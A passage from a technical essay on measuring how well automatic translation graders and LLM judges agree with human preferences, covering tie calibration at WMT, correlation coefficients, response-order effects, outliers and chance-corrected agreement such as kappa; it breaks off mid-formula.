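The ranking of the 2022 graders changed drastically with the choice of measure. The table shows four of them and the grader that always ties, with ranks out of 18 in brackets. GEMBA-GPT-4 is the LLM-based grader from the first section that tied most pairs.

| Grader | tau-b | tau-10 | acc_eq, exact ties only | acc_eq, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | -0.367 (15) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) |
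| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | -0.459 (16) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) |
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) |
| REUSE | -0.074 (18) | -0.134 (13) | 0.319 (13) | 0.534 (17) |
| Always ties | 0.000 (17) | -1.000 (18) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first under tau-b, fifteenth under tau-10 and sixth under calibrated accuracy. Its low tau-10 rank is an artefact of the formula, which penalises a tie as much as a reversed pair when people have a preference. A random guess is right half the time, so it scores better on average than a tie on these pairs. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would raise its tau-10 from -0.459 to about 0.15, even though random guesses contain no information about quality.

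Calibrated accuracy avoids this, but its values are easy to misread. The best grader's 0.605 is only seven points above the 0.534 that a grader gets for always answering "tie". A score near 0.534 means little. REUSE, for example, ordered translations slightly worse than chance, yet calibration raised its accuracy to 0.534 by turning most of its score differences into ties.

Deutsch and colleagues suggest calculating precision and recall separately for ties and rankings, which makes such cases visible. For ties, precision is the share of the grader's ties that people also tied, T_hm / (T_hm + T_m), and recall is the share of human ties that the grader found, T_hm / (T_hm + T_h). For rankings, precision is C / (C + D + T_h) and recall is C / (C + D + T_m). A grader that calls every pair a tie has perfect tie recall but a ranking recall of zero. At almost every threshold, even COMET-22, one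 of the strongest graders in 2022, was better at recognising ties than at ordering the remaining pairs. Many of its correct ties were probably pairs of error-free translations, since most human ties were such pairs.

### Objections to the fitted threshold

Tie calibration fits each threshold to the same human scores it uses to evaluate the grader. Ordinary overfitting is a minor worry because only one number is fitted to 120,000 pairs. The more serious complaint is that some graders gain more from the fitting than others.

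In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding tiny random amounts to the scores of MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM, an LLM-based grader that also gives only a limited set of scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. A fair measure should not rate the noisy versions higher. Perrella and colleagues then removed pairs from WMT's 2023 Chinese-English data to vary the share of human ties. When human ties were scarce, the noisy versions scored significantly higher than the originals. With no human ties, noisy GEMBA-MQM would rank second among the graders they compared, and the original second to last.

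To see why, suppose people also tie a share p of the pairs that a grader ties. Keeping those ties gets p of the pairs right, while breaking them at random gets half of the rest right, or (1 - p)/2. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is below one third. Calibration can add ties to a grader's output but can't break existing ones, so when human ties are rare, a grader with decimal scores has an advantage unrelated to how well it judges quality. The share of human ties in WMT's test sets has ranged from 15% to 53%, so this is a practical problem. The advantage also contradicts Deutsch and colleagues' claim that their method has no systematic bias for or against ties.

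Perrella and colleagues recommend against calibrating on the test set. That alone wouldn't remove the advantage, because a threshold fitted to other data with few human ties would also be close to zero. Removing it would require a calibration method that can break a grader's ties as well as add them.

A threshold chosen on other data may not suit the test set. Deutsch and colleagues took BLEURT-20, another learned quality score, and swapped its thresholds between the 2021 and 2022 data. For English-German, the thresholds differed by only 0.03 and accuracy changed by about 2%. For Chinese-English, where people tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, neither year's threshold worked well on the other year's data. They conclude that fitting on the test set is fairer for comparing graders, since every grader goes through the same procedure. They also note that researchers in speech translation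 have optimised parts of their evaluation on test data.

Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a grader could separate ties from real differences under the best possible threshold. But a developer who uses the grader on new outputs has no human scores to fit a threshold to, and has to choose one in advance. For that developer, poor transfer between data sets is a weakness of the grader, and calibrating on the test set hides it.

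Calibrated ties can also be inconsistent with any ranking. With a threshold of 1, translations that score 3 and 4 tie, as do translations that score 4 and 5, but the translation with 5 still beats the one with 3. Deutsch and colleagues accept this and note that significance tests between pairs have the same property. The inconsistency does no harm if the developer only needs a verdict on each pair. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that they know of no way to prove their method is fairer than the alternatives. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025), which Freitag co-wrote, cites the criticism by Perrella and colleagues as evidence that tie calibration is unreliable. The study avoids the problem by comparing only whole systems, whose average scores rarely tie.

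### Small differences still count as much as large ones

Tie-aware accuracy distinguishes ties from preferences, but ignores how strong a preference is. Humans rated none of the six pairs in the first section's example as a tie, so tie-aware accuracy can't distinguish graders P and Q any better than pairwise accuracy can.

In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) found signs that this matters in practice. They built an imaginary grader for each type of translation error, which detected every error of that type and ignored all others. The graders' tie-aware accuracy depended more on how common their error type was (a rank correlation of 0.66) than on how heavily people penalised each error (0.30). A grader can therefore do well by catching many trivial errors. A grader that saw only the translation, and so couldn't check it against the source, ranked sixth of 26 on the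 2024 English-German data.

Dilanni and Deutsch also treated two further rounds of human scores for the 2023 English-German data as if they came from automatic graders. Tie-aware accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automatic graders, while a correlation-based measure that uses the sizes of the differences ranked them first and second. If repeated human judgements are the best available guide to human judgement, they should rank at the top. Tie-aware accuracy may have ranked them lower partly because of the problem that Perrella and colleagues identified, since scores based on error counts take only a limited set of values.

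### Ties in comparisons of chat answers

An LLM judge that compares two chat answers can return a tie directly, so no threshold is necessary. The researcher still has to choose between two measures of agreement. Exact agreement, which is acc_eq without calibration, is the share of all pairs on which the judge and people give the same verdict (first answer, second answer or tie). Directional agreement leaves out every pair that the judge or people called a tie, which gives C / (C + D).

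Directional agreement and exact agreement can rank judges differently. Suppose people tie 35 of 100 pairs. Judge A never ties and picks the preferred answer in 52 of the other 65. Judge B ties 40 pairs, including 25 that people also tied. That leaves 50 pairs on which both B and people name a winner, and B picks the preferred answer in 38 of them. A has the higher directional agreement, 80% against 76%, but B has the higher exact agreement, 63% against 52%.

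The choice can also make a large difference for a single judge. When Sood compared one LLM's scores with another's, directional agreement was 73.6%. His figures imply that exact agreement was only about 44%, because the reference scores differed in every pair, so each of the judge's ties counts as wrong.

That judge scored answers separately and tied often. Judges that compare answers side by side can tie too rarely. In *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026), a study of emotional support messages, three LLM judges called a tie in less than 0.5% of comparisons. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) had LLM judges compare answers to programming problems for different kinds of user, and the overall result was a tie in at most 6% of cases. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, by contrast, call a tie in roughly 30 to 40% of their votes. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove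 that the judges tie too rarely. However, a judge that never ties can't exceed 65% exact agreement with people who tie 35% of pairs.

Itzhak and colleagues also report 89% agreement between people and the judges on comparisons that used the original problems. This is weak evidence about ties because the human study covered only 32 comparisons in total, and it included only those on which at least two LLM judges agreed, which probably removed many of the close cases.

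The case for crediting ties is weaker for chat votes than for translation scores, because human ties can mean different things in the two kinds of data. In the WMT data, a tie usually means that expert translators found no errors in either translation. In a chat data set, it may mean that the question was easy, as Tang and colleagues argued about Chatbot Arena, or that annotators disagreed and their preferences cancelled out, as in HelpSteer2. A judge that names a winner in such a pair hasn't necessarily made a mistake. For chat judges, directional agreement is therefore a safer headline figure than exact agreement, provided that the researcher also reports how often people and the judge tied.

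### The rules at WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT has kept tie-aware accuracy for individual translations despite the criticism. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) used it with tie calibration in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, comparing only translations of the same source text. Most of the human scores that year came from a 0-to-100 slider, which makes exact ties less likely. A grader that was given only the source text, and so gave every translation of it the same score, averaged 0.193 across 14 language pairs. The equivalent figure for English-German in 2022 was 0.534, so tie-aware accuracies from different years are not comparable unless this baseline is reported with them.

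YiSi-1, an older method that measures how similar a translation is to a human one, unexpectedly came first in 2025 with 0.558. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.489, although it was among the best graders at comparing whole systems. Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder and longer texts may have contributed. The bias that Perrella and colleagues found is another possible cause. Human ties were rare in 2025, and if the LLM judges gave mostly round scores, calibration would have left many of their ties unbroken. Adding a little noise to their scores would test this.

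WMT (2026) announced that it would rank graders that year by the correlation of their scores with human scores, both for individual texts and for whole systems. It left the details of the evaluation for later and did not specify a rule for ties. WMT also introduced a separate task in which graders decide whether a translation is free of errors. It evaluates their answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. Developers whose graders output scores must supply a cut-off when they submit, before the human judgements are complete. The task therefore tests whether a grader can recognise error-free translations, the source of most human ties in 2022, without fitting the cut-off to the test data.

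## Correlating grader scores with graded preferences

A correlation measures how closely the human grades for a list of pairs and the grader's score differences for the same pairs rise and fall together. Its main attraction is that it uses the whole grading scale. Pairwise accuracy treats grades of +3 and +1 the same, because both mean that the first response is better, and tie-aware accuracy adds only a third category, for ties. WMT stopped using this kind of measure to compare systems in 2021, but plans to return to it in 2026.

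Researchers who correlate grader scores with graded preferences don't have to choose weights for strong and slight preferences, because reversing a strong preference usually lowers the correlation more than reversing a slight one. They also don't need a threshold for ties, because a score difference of 0.01 counts as a very small difference instead of a judgement that one response is better. In Dilanni and Deutsch's test, the measure that ranked repeated human judgements highest was based on correlation.

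### Three coefficients and their assumptions

Let h be the human grade of a pair and g the grader's score difference, with h̄ and ḡ as their averages over all pairs. Pearson's correlation is:

r = Σ(h - h̄)(g - ḡ) / √(Σ(h - h̄)² × Σ(g - ḡ)²)

A pair raises r if its grade and its score difference are both above average or both below, and raises it more the further they are from average. r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, -1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. Pearson's r therefore treats the steps of the human scale as equal, so that +3 is as far above +2 as +2 is above +1. It is also lower when a grader's score differences follow a curve, even if they are in the right order.

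Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, as Macháček and Bojar (2013) note in *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*. The researcher ranks the pairs by human grade, ranks them again by score difference, and correlates the two sets of ranks. If there are n pairs without ties, and d is the gap between a pair's two ranks, the formula simplifies to:

rho = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

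For grader P, the ranks differ only for pairs 5 and 6, by one place each, so rho is 1 - 12/210, or 0.94.

Kendall's tau appeared earlier as a count over pairs of responses. Here each item is a pair of responses, so tau compares one pair with another. If people graded one pair +3 and another +1, the grader is concordant when it gives the larger score difference to the pair graded +3. The six pairs in the example give 15 such comparisons. R ties six of them, so the table uses tau-b, which accounts for ties.

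| Coefficient | Grader P | Grader Q | Grader R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Spearman | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Spearman and Kendall correlations assume only that the grades are in the right order. That is still a substantial assumption, because the order has to hold across prompts and annotators. A "+2" from one person about a poem must represent a stronger preference than a "+1" from someone else about a piece of code.

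All three coefficients separate P from Q, which plain accuracy could not do. But Pearson ranks R first, while Spearman and Kendall rank P first.

The disagreement comes from the middle of the scale. P's mistakes swap a pair graded +1 with a pair graded -1. No pair in the example has a grade of zero, so these two pairs are adjacent in rank, and the swap is the smallest possible error under the rank correlations. Swapping +1 and +2 would lower them just as much, even though the grader would still pick the right response in both pairs. Under Pearson, the step from -1 to +1 is two points, twice the size of any other step.

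But that double step comes from skipping zero in the coding and doesn't measure how strongly people felt. If the researcher recodes the human grades in equal steps, as -2.5, -1.5, -0.5, +0.5, +1.5 and +2.5, Pearson becomes 0.90 for P and 0.88 for R. This reverses the order of the two graders, even though the judgements haven't changed. HelpSteer2-Preference, which left out the tie option, has the same double step in the middle of its scale.

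### How well a grader can do without any sense of strength

R's high scores are a more serious problem. It gets the best Pearson correlation of the three, although its score differences contain no information about strength. If people prefer the first response in half of the pairs and the second in the other half, and their grades average zero, the Pearson correlation of a grader that always picks the right response by the same margin is:

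r = average strength / √(average squared strength)

In the example, the ratio is 2/2.16, or 0.93. If every human strength lies between 1 and 3, the ratio can't fall below 0.87. A grader could therefore reach a Pearson correlation of 0.87 on such a scale just by getting the direction of each preference right, so a correlation of 0.87 isn't evidence that it tracks preference strength.

Pearson can also fail to detect information about strength in a grader's scores. Suppose a grader's score difference is always the cube of the human grade, so it is 1 for a slight preference, 8 for a clear one and 27 for a strong one. This grader orders every pair correctly by strength, and its Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1.00. But its Pearson correlation is 0.93, the same as R's to two decimals.

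Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with two invented graders. The one with noisy but roughly linear scores has a higher Pearson correlation, while the one that ranks everything correctly but whose scores follow a curve has a higher Kendall correlation. They advise reporting both coefficients when an application needs linear scores as well as correct rankings. For graded preferences, it would also help to recompute the correlation after replacing every score difference with its sign. This lowers P's Pearson correlation from 0.86 to 0.62, so the sizes of its differences contribute a good deal, but it leaves R's unchanged.

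### The order in which the responses are listed

The sign of a human grade depends on which response is listed first. Reversing a pair changes the sign of both the human grade and the score difference, which doesn't affect accuracy but can greatly change a correlation.

Many preference data sets store each pair as a chosen response followed by a rejected one. If the researcher lists the six example pairs this way, the human grades become 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. P's score differences become 3, 3, 2, 2, -1 and -1, Q's become -1, -1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and R's are all 1. Pearson is now 0.96 for P and -0.96 for Q. It is undefined for R, because R's differences no longer vary and the formula divides by zero. Spearman and Kendall are both 1.00 for P, even though P still picks the wrong response in two pairs.

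The correlation has changed because the direction of the preference no longer varies. In the original list, much of the variation in the grades was between positive and negative, so a grader could do well by getting the direction right. With the preferred response always first, the correlation depends only on whether the grader's margin increases with the strength of the preference. A grader could even be wrong about every pair and still get 1.00 on all three coefficients, if its score differences were -1 for the strong preferences, -2 for the middling ones and -3 for the slight ones.

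Including every pair in both orders solves the problem. Each pair then contributes h and g once, and -h and -g once, so both averages are zero and Pearson reduces to:

r = Σhg / √(Σh² × Σg²)

Reversing a pair changes neither the product hg nor the squares, so the result no longer depends on which response came first. In the example, the values stay at 0.86, 0.29 and 0.93, because each of the six pairs already has a mirror image in the list. The researcher can also rank the doubled list for Spearman or Kendall. But the extra rows add no evidence, so margins of error should still reflect the original number of pairs.

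This version also detects a bias that an ordinary correlation can miss. Some LLM judges that compare two responses side by side favour whichever comes first. Suppose a judge gave the same verdicts as R, plus 10 points for the first response. It would prefer the first response in all six pairs and have an accuracy of 0.50, but its ordinary Pearson correlation would still be 0.93, because adding a constant to every verdict doesn't change the correlation. Including each pair in both orders lowers the correlation to 0.09.

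When people rate each response separately, the order of the responses becomes a problem only if the researcher converts the ratings into differences. Correlating the ratings directly with the grader's scores avoids this because no response comes first.

### A claim to have measured strength

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a conclusion about preference strength from a correlation of this kind. They trained a language model to act as a caregiver for simulated dementia patients, using a method called T²-GRPO, and had an LLM judge score the results for caregiving quality. To check the judge, they compared its judgements with people's on 400 pairs of responses, each with one from the new model and one from a baseline model. Three annotators, from a group of six caregivers and four experts, voted for the new model, the baseline or a tie.

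Song and colleagues coded the majority verdict as +1 for the new model, -1 for the baseline and 0 for a tie. They correlated these values with the judge's score for the new model minus its score for the baseline. Spearman's rho was 0.66 and Kendall's tau was 0.55. They suggest these correlations mean that the judge captures "the relative strength of preference" as well as its direction.

Correlating a judge's score differences with human verdicts coded +1, 0 or -1 doesn't show whether the judge tracks preference strength. A verdict is +1 whether the annotators found the new model's response slightly better or vastly better, so a judge that returned only the correct verdict would have a rho of 1.00. A judge that gave every pair a different score difference could not reach 1.00, even if it tracked strength perfectly, because it would rank pairs that share the same human code. Its highest possible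 rho is about √(1 - Σp³), where each p is the share of pairs with a given code. If 60% of pairs are coded +1, 25% are 0 and 15% are -1, the maximum is 0.87.

We can also use the published counts to estimate roughly how well the judge would have done without any sizes. Song and colleagues converted score differences into verdicts by calling any difference within 0.05 a tie. They chose 0.05 because it was the median size of the difference among human ties, so about half of those ties should fall within it. The judge named a winner in 51 human ties, which implies about 102 human ties in total. In the other 298 pairs, it agreed with people on 274 and named the opposite winner in 24.

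If we keep only these verdicts and discard the sizes of the score differences, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's would be (274 - 24)/√(298 × 349), or 0.78, with each pair listed in both orders. Here 349 is the number of pairs in which the judge named a winner. With the new model always listed first, as in the study, the correlation also depends on how often the new model won, and the study's other agreement figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7. Verdicts alone would therefore have given about as high a correlation as the reported 0.66, and the result changes noticeably depending on whether pairs are listed in one order or both.

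The annotators agreed with one another much more when the baseline was the small model Qwen3.5-9B than when it was GPT-5.4. When the baselines are pooled, a judge could get a positive correlation just by recognising which baseline was weak, without detecting differences between individual pairs.

The evidence that the judge gets the direction of preference right is much better, since it matched people on about 92% of the pairs in which they named a winner. The researchers could also test strength more fairly by using the three votes per pair to check whether the judge's score difference is larger when the vote was three to none than when it was two to one. That would test whether the judge tracks consensus, but not whether it tracks how strongly each person felt.

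### Why the translation contest kept changing its measure

WMT has repeatedly had to choose between these coefficients when correlating human scores for whole translation systems with a grader's scores for the same systems. From 2007 to 2013 it used Spearman because it makes fewer assumptions about the data than Pearson, according to *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*.

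In 2013, Macháček and Bojar complained that Spearman was sometimes "too harsh". It penalises a grader as much for reversing two systems of almost equal quality as for reversing two that are far apart. The human ranking of such close systems is also uncertain, so the grader may not have made a mistake. They reported three alternatives alongside Spearman. One was Pearson, and another gave the same rank to systems that the human judgements couldn't reliably separate. The third gave each system a "fuzzy rank", the average rank of all systems that were not significantly better or worse than it.

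WMT switched to Pearson in 2014. In *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task*, Macháček and Bojar (2014) argued that the penalty for swapping two systems should depend on how hard they were to tell apart. They acknowledged that Pearson also tests whether the relationship is linear, but didn't expect this to harm any grader, because the systems were of comparable quality and a grader is likely to behave linearly over a small range of scores. For translation into English, the same grader came first under both coefficients, but UPC-STOUT fell from second under Spearman to fourth under Pearson.

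The 2014 results also showed how much a correlation depends on the range of quality in the test set. For English-French, every grader had a Pearson correlation above 0.88. For English-German, which had 18 systems of similar quality, none exceeded 0.36, and Macháček and Bojar left that language pair out of the averages. Correlations with graded preferences have the same problem. Removing the two strongest pairs from the example lowers P's Pearson correlation from 0.86 to 0.60, although P has not changed. Correlations from two data sets are therefore hard to compare if one has many more strong preferences than the other.

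### Outliers and unequal scales

Pearson has the opposite weakness when a few systems are much worse than the rest. Most graders can recognise a very bad system, and because its scores are far from the average, it can dominate the correlation. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recalculated the 2019 results without such systems, and the table shows some of the changes. BLEU, an old and widely used grader, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one, while YiSi-2 compares the machine translation directly with the source text.

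| Grader and language pair | Pearson, all systems | Pearson, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1, English-German | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU, English-German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2, English-German | 0.92 | -0.01 |
| BLEU, English-Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2, English-Russian | -0.77 | 0.13 |

Two outliers among the 22 English-German systems made YiSi-2 look like a good grader, although its scores for the other 20 had no linear relationship with human scores. The two outliers also hid most of the gap between BLEU and YiSi-1. An outlier can also make a grader look worse than it is. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English-Russian system, which produced a strongly negative correlation.

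To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human score was from the median. They divided this distance by 1.483 times the median distance and removed any system whose result exceeded 2.5. Medians suit this purpose because an extreme score hardly affects them, whereas it would inflate a standard deviation. The researchers ignored the grader's scores when choosing which systems to remove, since an unusual grader score might be a mistake that the evaluation should count. They also warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because removing a terrible system would hide the error of a grader that scored it highly.

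Correlations were also unstable when computed on only a few systems. For German-English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was -1, even though the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether graders became less reliable as translations improved.

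These results undermine the 2014 argument for Pearson, which relied on the systems being of comparable quality. They also contributed to WMT's decision to adopt pairwise accuracy for comparing systems in 2021. The other influence was *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), which used 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems at Microsoft. Kocmi and colleagues correlated the difference between two systems' human scores with the difference between their automatic scores, which is close to what a researcher does with graded preferences. But several graders, including COMET, used different ranges of scores for translation into English and out of it. The same difference in score therefore didn't mean the same thing in every language pair, so they rejected both Pearson and Spearman for this comparison.

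They proposed pairwise accuracy instead, arguing that a grader's most important job is to decide reliably which of two systems is better. They treated the size of a score difference mainly as a guide to how confident one can be in that decision. They partly accounted for human preference strength by also calculating accuracy on only the pairs with a statistically significant difference in human scores. This left 1,717 of the 3,344 pairs and raised COMET's accuracy from 83.4% to 96.5%, while the order of the 12 graders stayed essentially the same.

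*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* points out that pairwise accuracy reduces the influence of outliers but ignores the size of the difference between systems. WMT had abandoned Spearman because of that same blindness to size. In 2024, it replaced pairwise accuracy with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the grader's confidence with people's.

Both objections to Pearson apply to graded preferences in a slightly different form. Human grades from -3 to +3 can't contain extreme outliers, but a reward model's score differences can, because its scores have no upper limit. If P gave the first example pair a difference of +30 instead of +3, its Pearson correlation would fall from 0.86 to 0.70. Spearman and Kendall would not change, because +30 has the same rank as +3.

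Using ranks doesn't correct for a grader whose scale varies between categories. Suppose a grader reproduces human grades exactly on writing prompts but gives ten times the human grade on coding prompts. If each category contains one pair at every grade from -3 to +3 except zero, the correlation within each category is 1.00, but across both categories Pearson is 0.77 and Spearman is 0.88. Accuracy is 100% within each category and overall. A researcher who suspects that a grader's scale varies between categories should therefore calculate the correlation within each category and then average the results. If groups of annotators use the human scale differently, the researcher should do the same for each group.

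### Correlating the sizes alone

The correlations so far mix two abilities, getting the direction right and getting the strength right. Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a measure in December 2025 that isolates strength. They call it the Pearson Distance Correlation. It assumes that each item has a true utility u, and that the grader predicts a utility û. For two items X and X' drawn independently at random, the measure is:

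PDC = Pearson correlation between |u(X) - u(X')| and |û(X) - û(X')|

The vertical bars indicate absolute values, so the measure ignores which item is better and uses only the size of the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues list four properties:

- **Affine invariance:** Multiplying all of the grader's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the result.
- **Distance sensitivity:** The result rises as the predicted gaps come closer to a linear function of the true gaps.
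- **Known baseline and scale:** 0 means that the predicted gaps are uncorrelated with the true ones, and 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship.
- **Ordinal independence:** A grader whose predicted gaps contain no information about the true gaps gets 0, however often it picks the better item.

They contrast this with calibration error, the average distance between predicted and true preference probabilities. Doubling every utility changes those probabilities and therefore the calibration error, even though the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities stay the same. Calibration error also combines mistakes about direction with mistakes about strength. A related method, EPIC, uses Pearson correlation to compare reward functions, but it correlates the rewards themselves and so retains information about direction.

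To demonstrate these properties, Kaufmann and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with normally distributed utilities and started with a grader that predicted them perfectly. They then damaged the predictions in two ways, reversing the sign of the predicted difference for some pairs and shuffling the sizes of the differences for others. Reversing signs left the distance correlation at 1, while shuffling all the sizes reduced it to about 0. Both changes increased calibration error. When they repeated the test with every utility doubled and increased by 5, the distance correlation was almost identical, but the calibration error changed.

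The simulation confirms that the measure doesn't respond to a change of sign, as its formula implies, because it takes absolute values. The simulation is less informative about real graders. A grader that scores items one at a time can't reverse one pair without changing at least one other gap, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

For the same reason, a high distance correlation can come from ranking alone. If a grader's score for each simulated item is just the item's position in the correct ranking, and utilities are normally distributed, its distance correlation is about 0.94. Items far apart in the ranking are usually far apart in utility too, so a correct order contains a lot of information about the gaps. Zero is therefore too low a baseline for a grader that scores many items and ranks them well. A better baseline is the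 distance correlation of the grader's own ranks, which would show how much its actual scores add.

A bigger practical obstacle is that the measure requires true utilities, which real data sets don't provide. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a large data set and treating its scores as the true utilities when evaluating models trained on smaller parts of the data. This is a reasonable way to test whether a new training method gets more out of limited data, but it doesn't show that gaps between scores match the strength of human preferences, because the reference scores also come from a reward model, with the limitations described earlier.

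The researcher can also correlate the absolute sizes of the human grades with the absolute sizes of the grader's score differences. This magnitude correlation doesn't depend on which response is listed first. It still assumes that the steps of the human scale are equal, unless the researcher uses Spearman instead of Pearson. It also treats an average grade of zero as no preference, even if the annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions.

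In the example, the human strengths are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. P's score differences match these in size, so its magnitude correlation is 1.00. Q's are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which gives -1.00. R's are all the same size, so its magnitude correlation is undefined. For a grader like R, the researcher should report that the score differences contain no information about strength, because leaving the result out would hide this flaw.

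The magnitude correlation does show R's weakness, but it can't replace accuracy. A grader that reversed every human grade, giving -3 for +3 and +1 for -1, would be wrong about every pair and still score 1.00. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore present their measure as an addition to accuracy.

Accuracy and magnitude correlation together can still miss whether a grader's errors fall on strong or weak preferences. For example, a fourth automatic grader, S, could copy every human grade except on the two strongest pairs, where it gives -3 for +3 and +3 for -3. Like P, S would have an accuracy of 0.67 and a magnitude correlation of 1.00, but it would pick the wrong response where people cared most. Pearson's correlation with each pair in both orders distinguishes the two graders, at 0.86 for P and -0.29 for S, as does strength-weighted accuracy, at 0.83 for P and 0.50 for S.

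## Agreement on the labels themselves, corrected for chance

Grader R had the highest Pearson correlation of the three imaginary graders (0.93), although it gives +1 or -1 even when people give +3 or -3. A grader can use smaller numbers than people do without lowering its Pearson correlation, because multiplying all its score differences by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. Some researchers consider that too lenient, so they treat the grader as one more rater, who should give the same labels as the others. They measure its agreement with statistics that psychologists and medical researchers use to compare human raters.

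Measuring agreement on the labels themselves is reasonable for an LLM judge that chooses from the same labels as people. It makes less sense for a reward model, because a researcher would first have to convert its scores into labels, as Afsharrad and colleagues did.

### Kappa and its relatives

Two raters who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. Let p_o be the share of pairs to which people and the grader give the same label. Let p_e be the share we would expect if both used each label as often as they do now, but assigned the labels at random:

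kappa = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the example, p_e is 1/6 for all three graders. P matches the human label in four of the six pairs, so its kappa is 0.60. Q and R each match it in two, so their kappa is 0.20, even though Q picks the wrong response in the two strongest pairs and R never picks the wrong one. When the human grade is +3, plain kappa penalises +1 and -3 equally, so it suits binary labels or categories without an order.

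Cohen added weighted kappa in 1968 for ordered labels. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes two common versions. The penalty for a disagreement grows in proportion to the distance between the labels in the linear version, and with the square of the distance in the quadratic version:

quadratic-weighted kappa = 1 - (average squared distance between paired labels) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

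The chance term comes from comparing every human label with every grader label, even when the two labels belong to different pairs. Two related measures cover other kinds of data.

| Measure | Suitable labels | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Binary labels, or categories without an order | Two |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any type, with a matching definition of distance | Any number, even if some labels are missing |
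| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings with equal steps | Two or more |

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with the expected disagreement calculated from all raters' pooled labels. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items rather than differences between raters and random error. Its "absolute agreement" version penalises a rater who always scores one point too high, while its "consistency" version does not. With squared distances between the label values, R gets a weighted kappa of 0.71, an alpha of 0.73 and an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation of 0.74, so the choice among the three matters little here.

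### How much of the gap is chance?

When the labels record only which response is better, correcting for chance adds no information to pairwise accuracy. If the researcher lists every pair in both orders, people prefer the first response exactly half the time. A grader without position bias does the same, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 2 × accuracy - 1. The same formula links accuracy to Kendall's tau when there are no ties.

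In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) argue that kappa should be the main figure reported for LLM judges. They tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. A judge with 85% raw agreement typically had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer and tie).

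But an agreement of 0.85 with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people tied. If kappa includes those pairs, 0.48 means the judge matched the human verdict on only about 65% of all pairs. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, Claude Opus 4.6 had 94.3% accuracy and a kappa of 0.879, close to the 0.886 that the formula for two labels gives. The MT-Bench results are therefore better evidence that judges handle ties badly than that chance inflates their scores.

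### Why R loses points

Weighted kappa separates R from P in a way that Pearson did not. The table shows it with two definitions of distance.

| Measure | Grader P | Grader Q | Grader R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa, distance between label values | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa, distance counted in categories | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

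Using the label values, R's squared distances from the human grades are 4, 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 1.67. The average expected by chance is 5.67, and 1 - 1.67/5.67 is 0.71. To see what happened to the 0.93, we can rewrite quadratic-weighted kappa in terms of Pearson's r. If s_h and s_g are the standard deviations of the human and grader labels, and m_h and m_g are their averages, then:

quadratic-weighted kappa = r × 2 × s_h × s_g / (s_h² + s_g² + (m_h - m_g)²)

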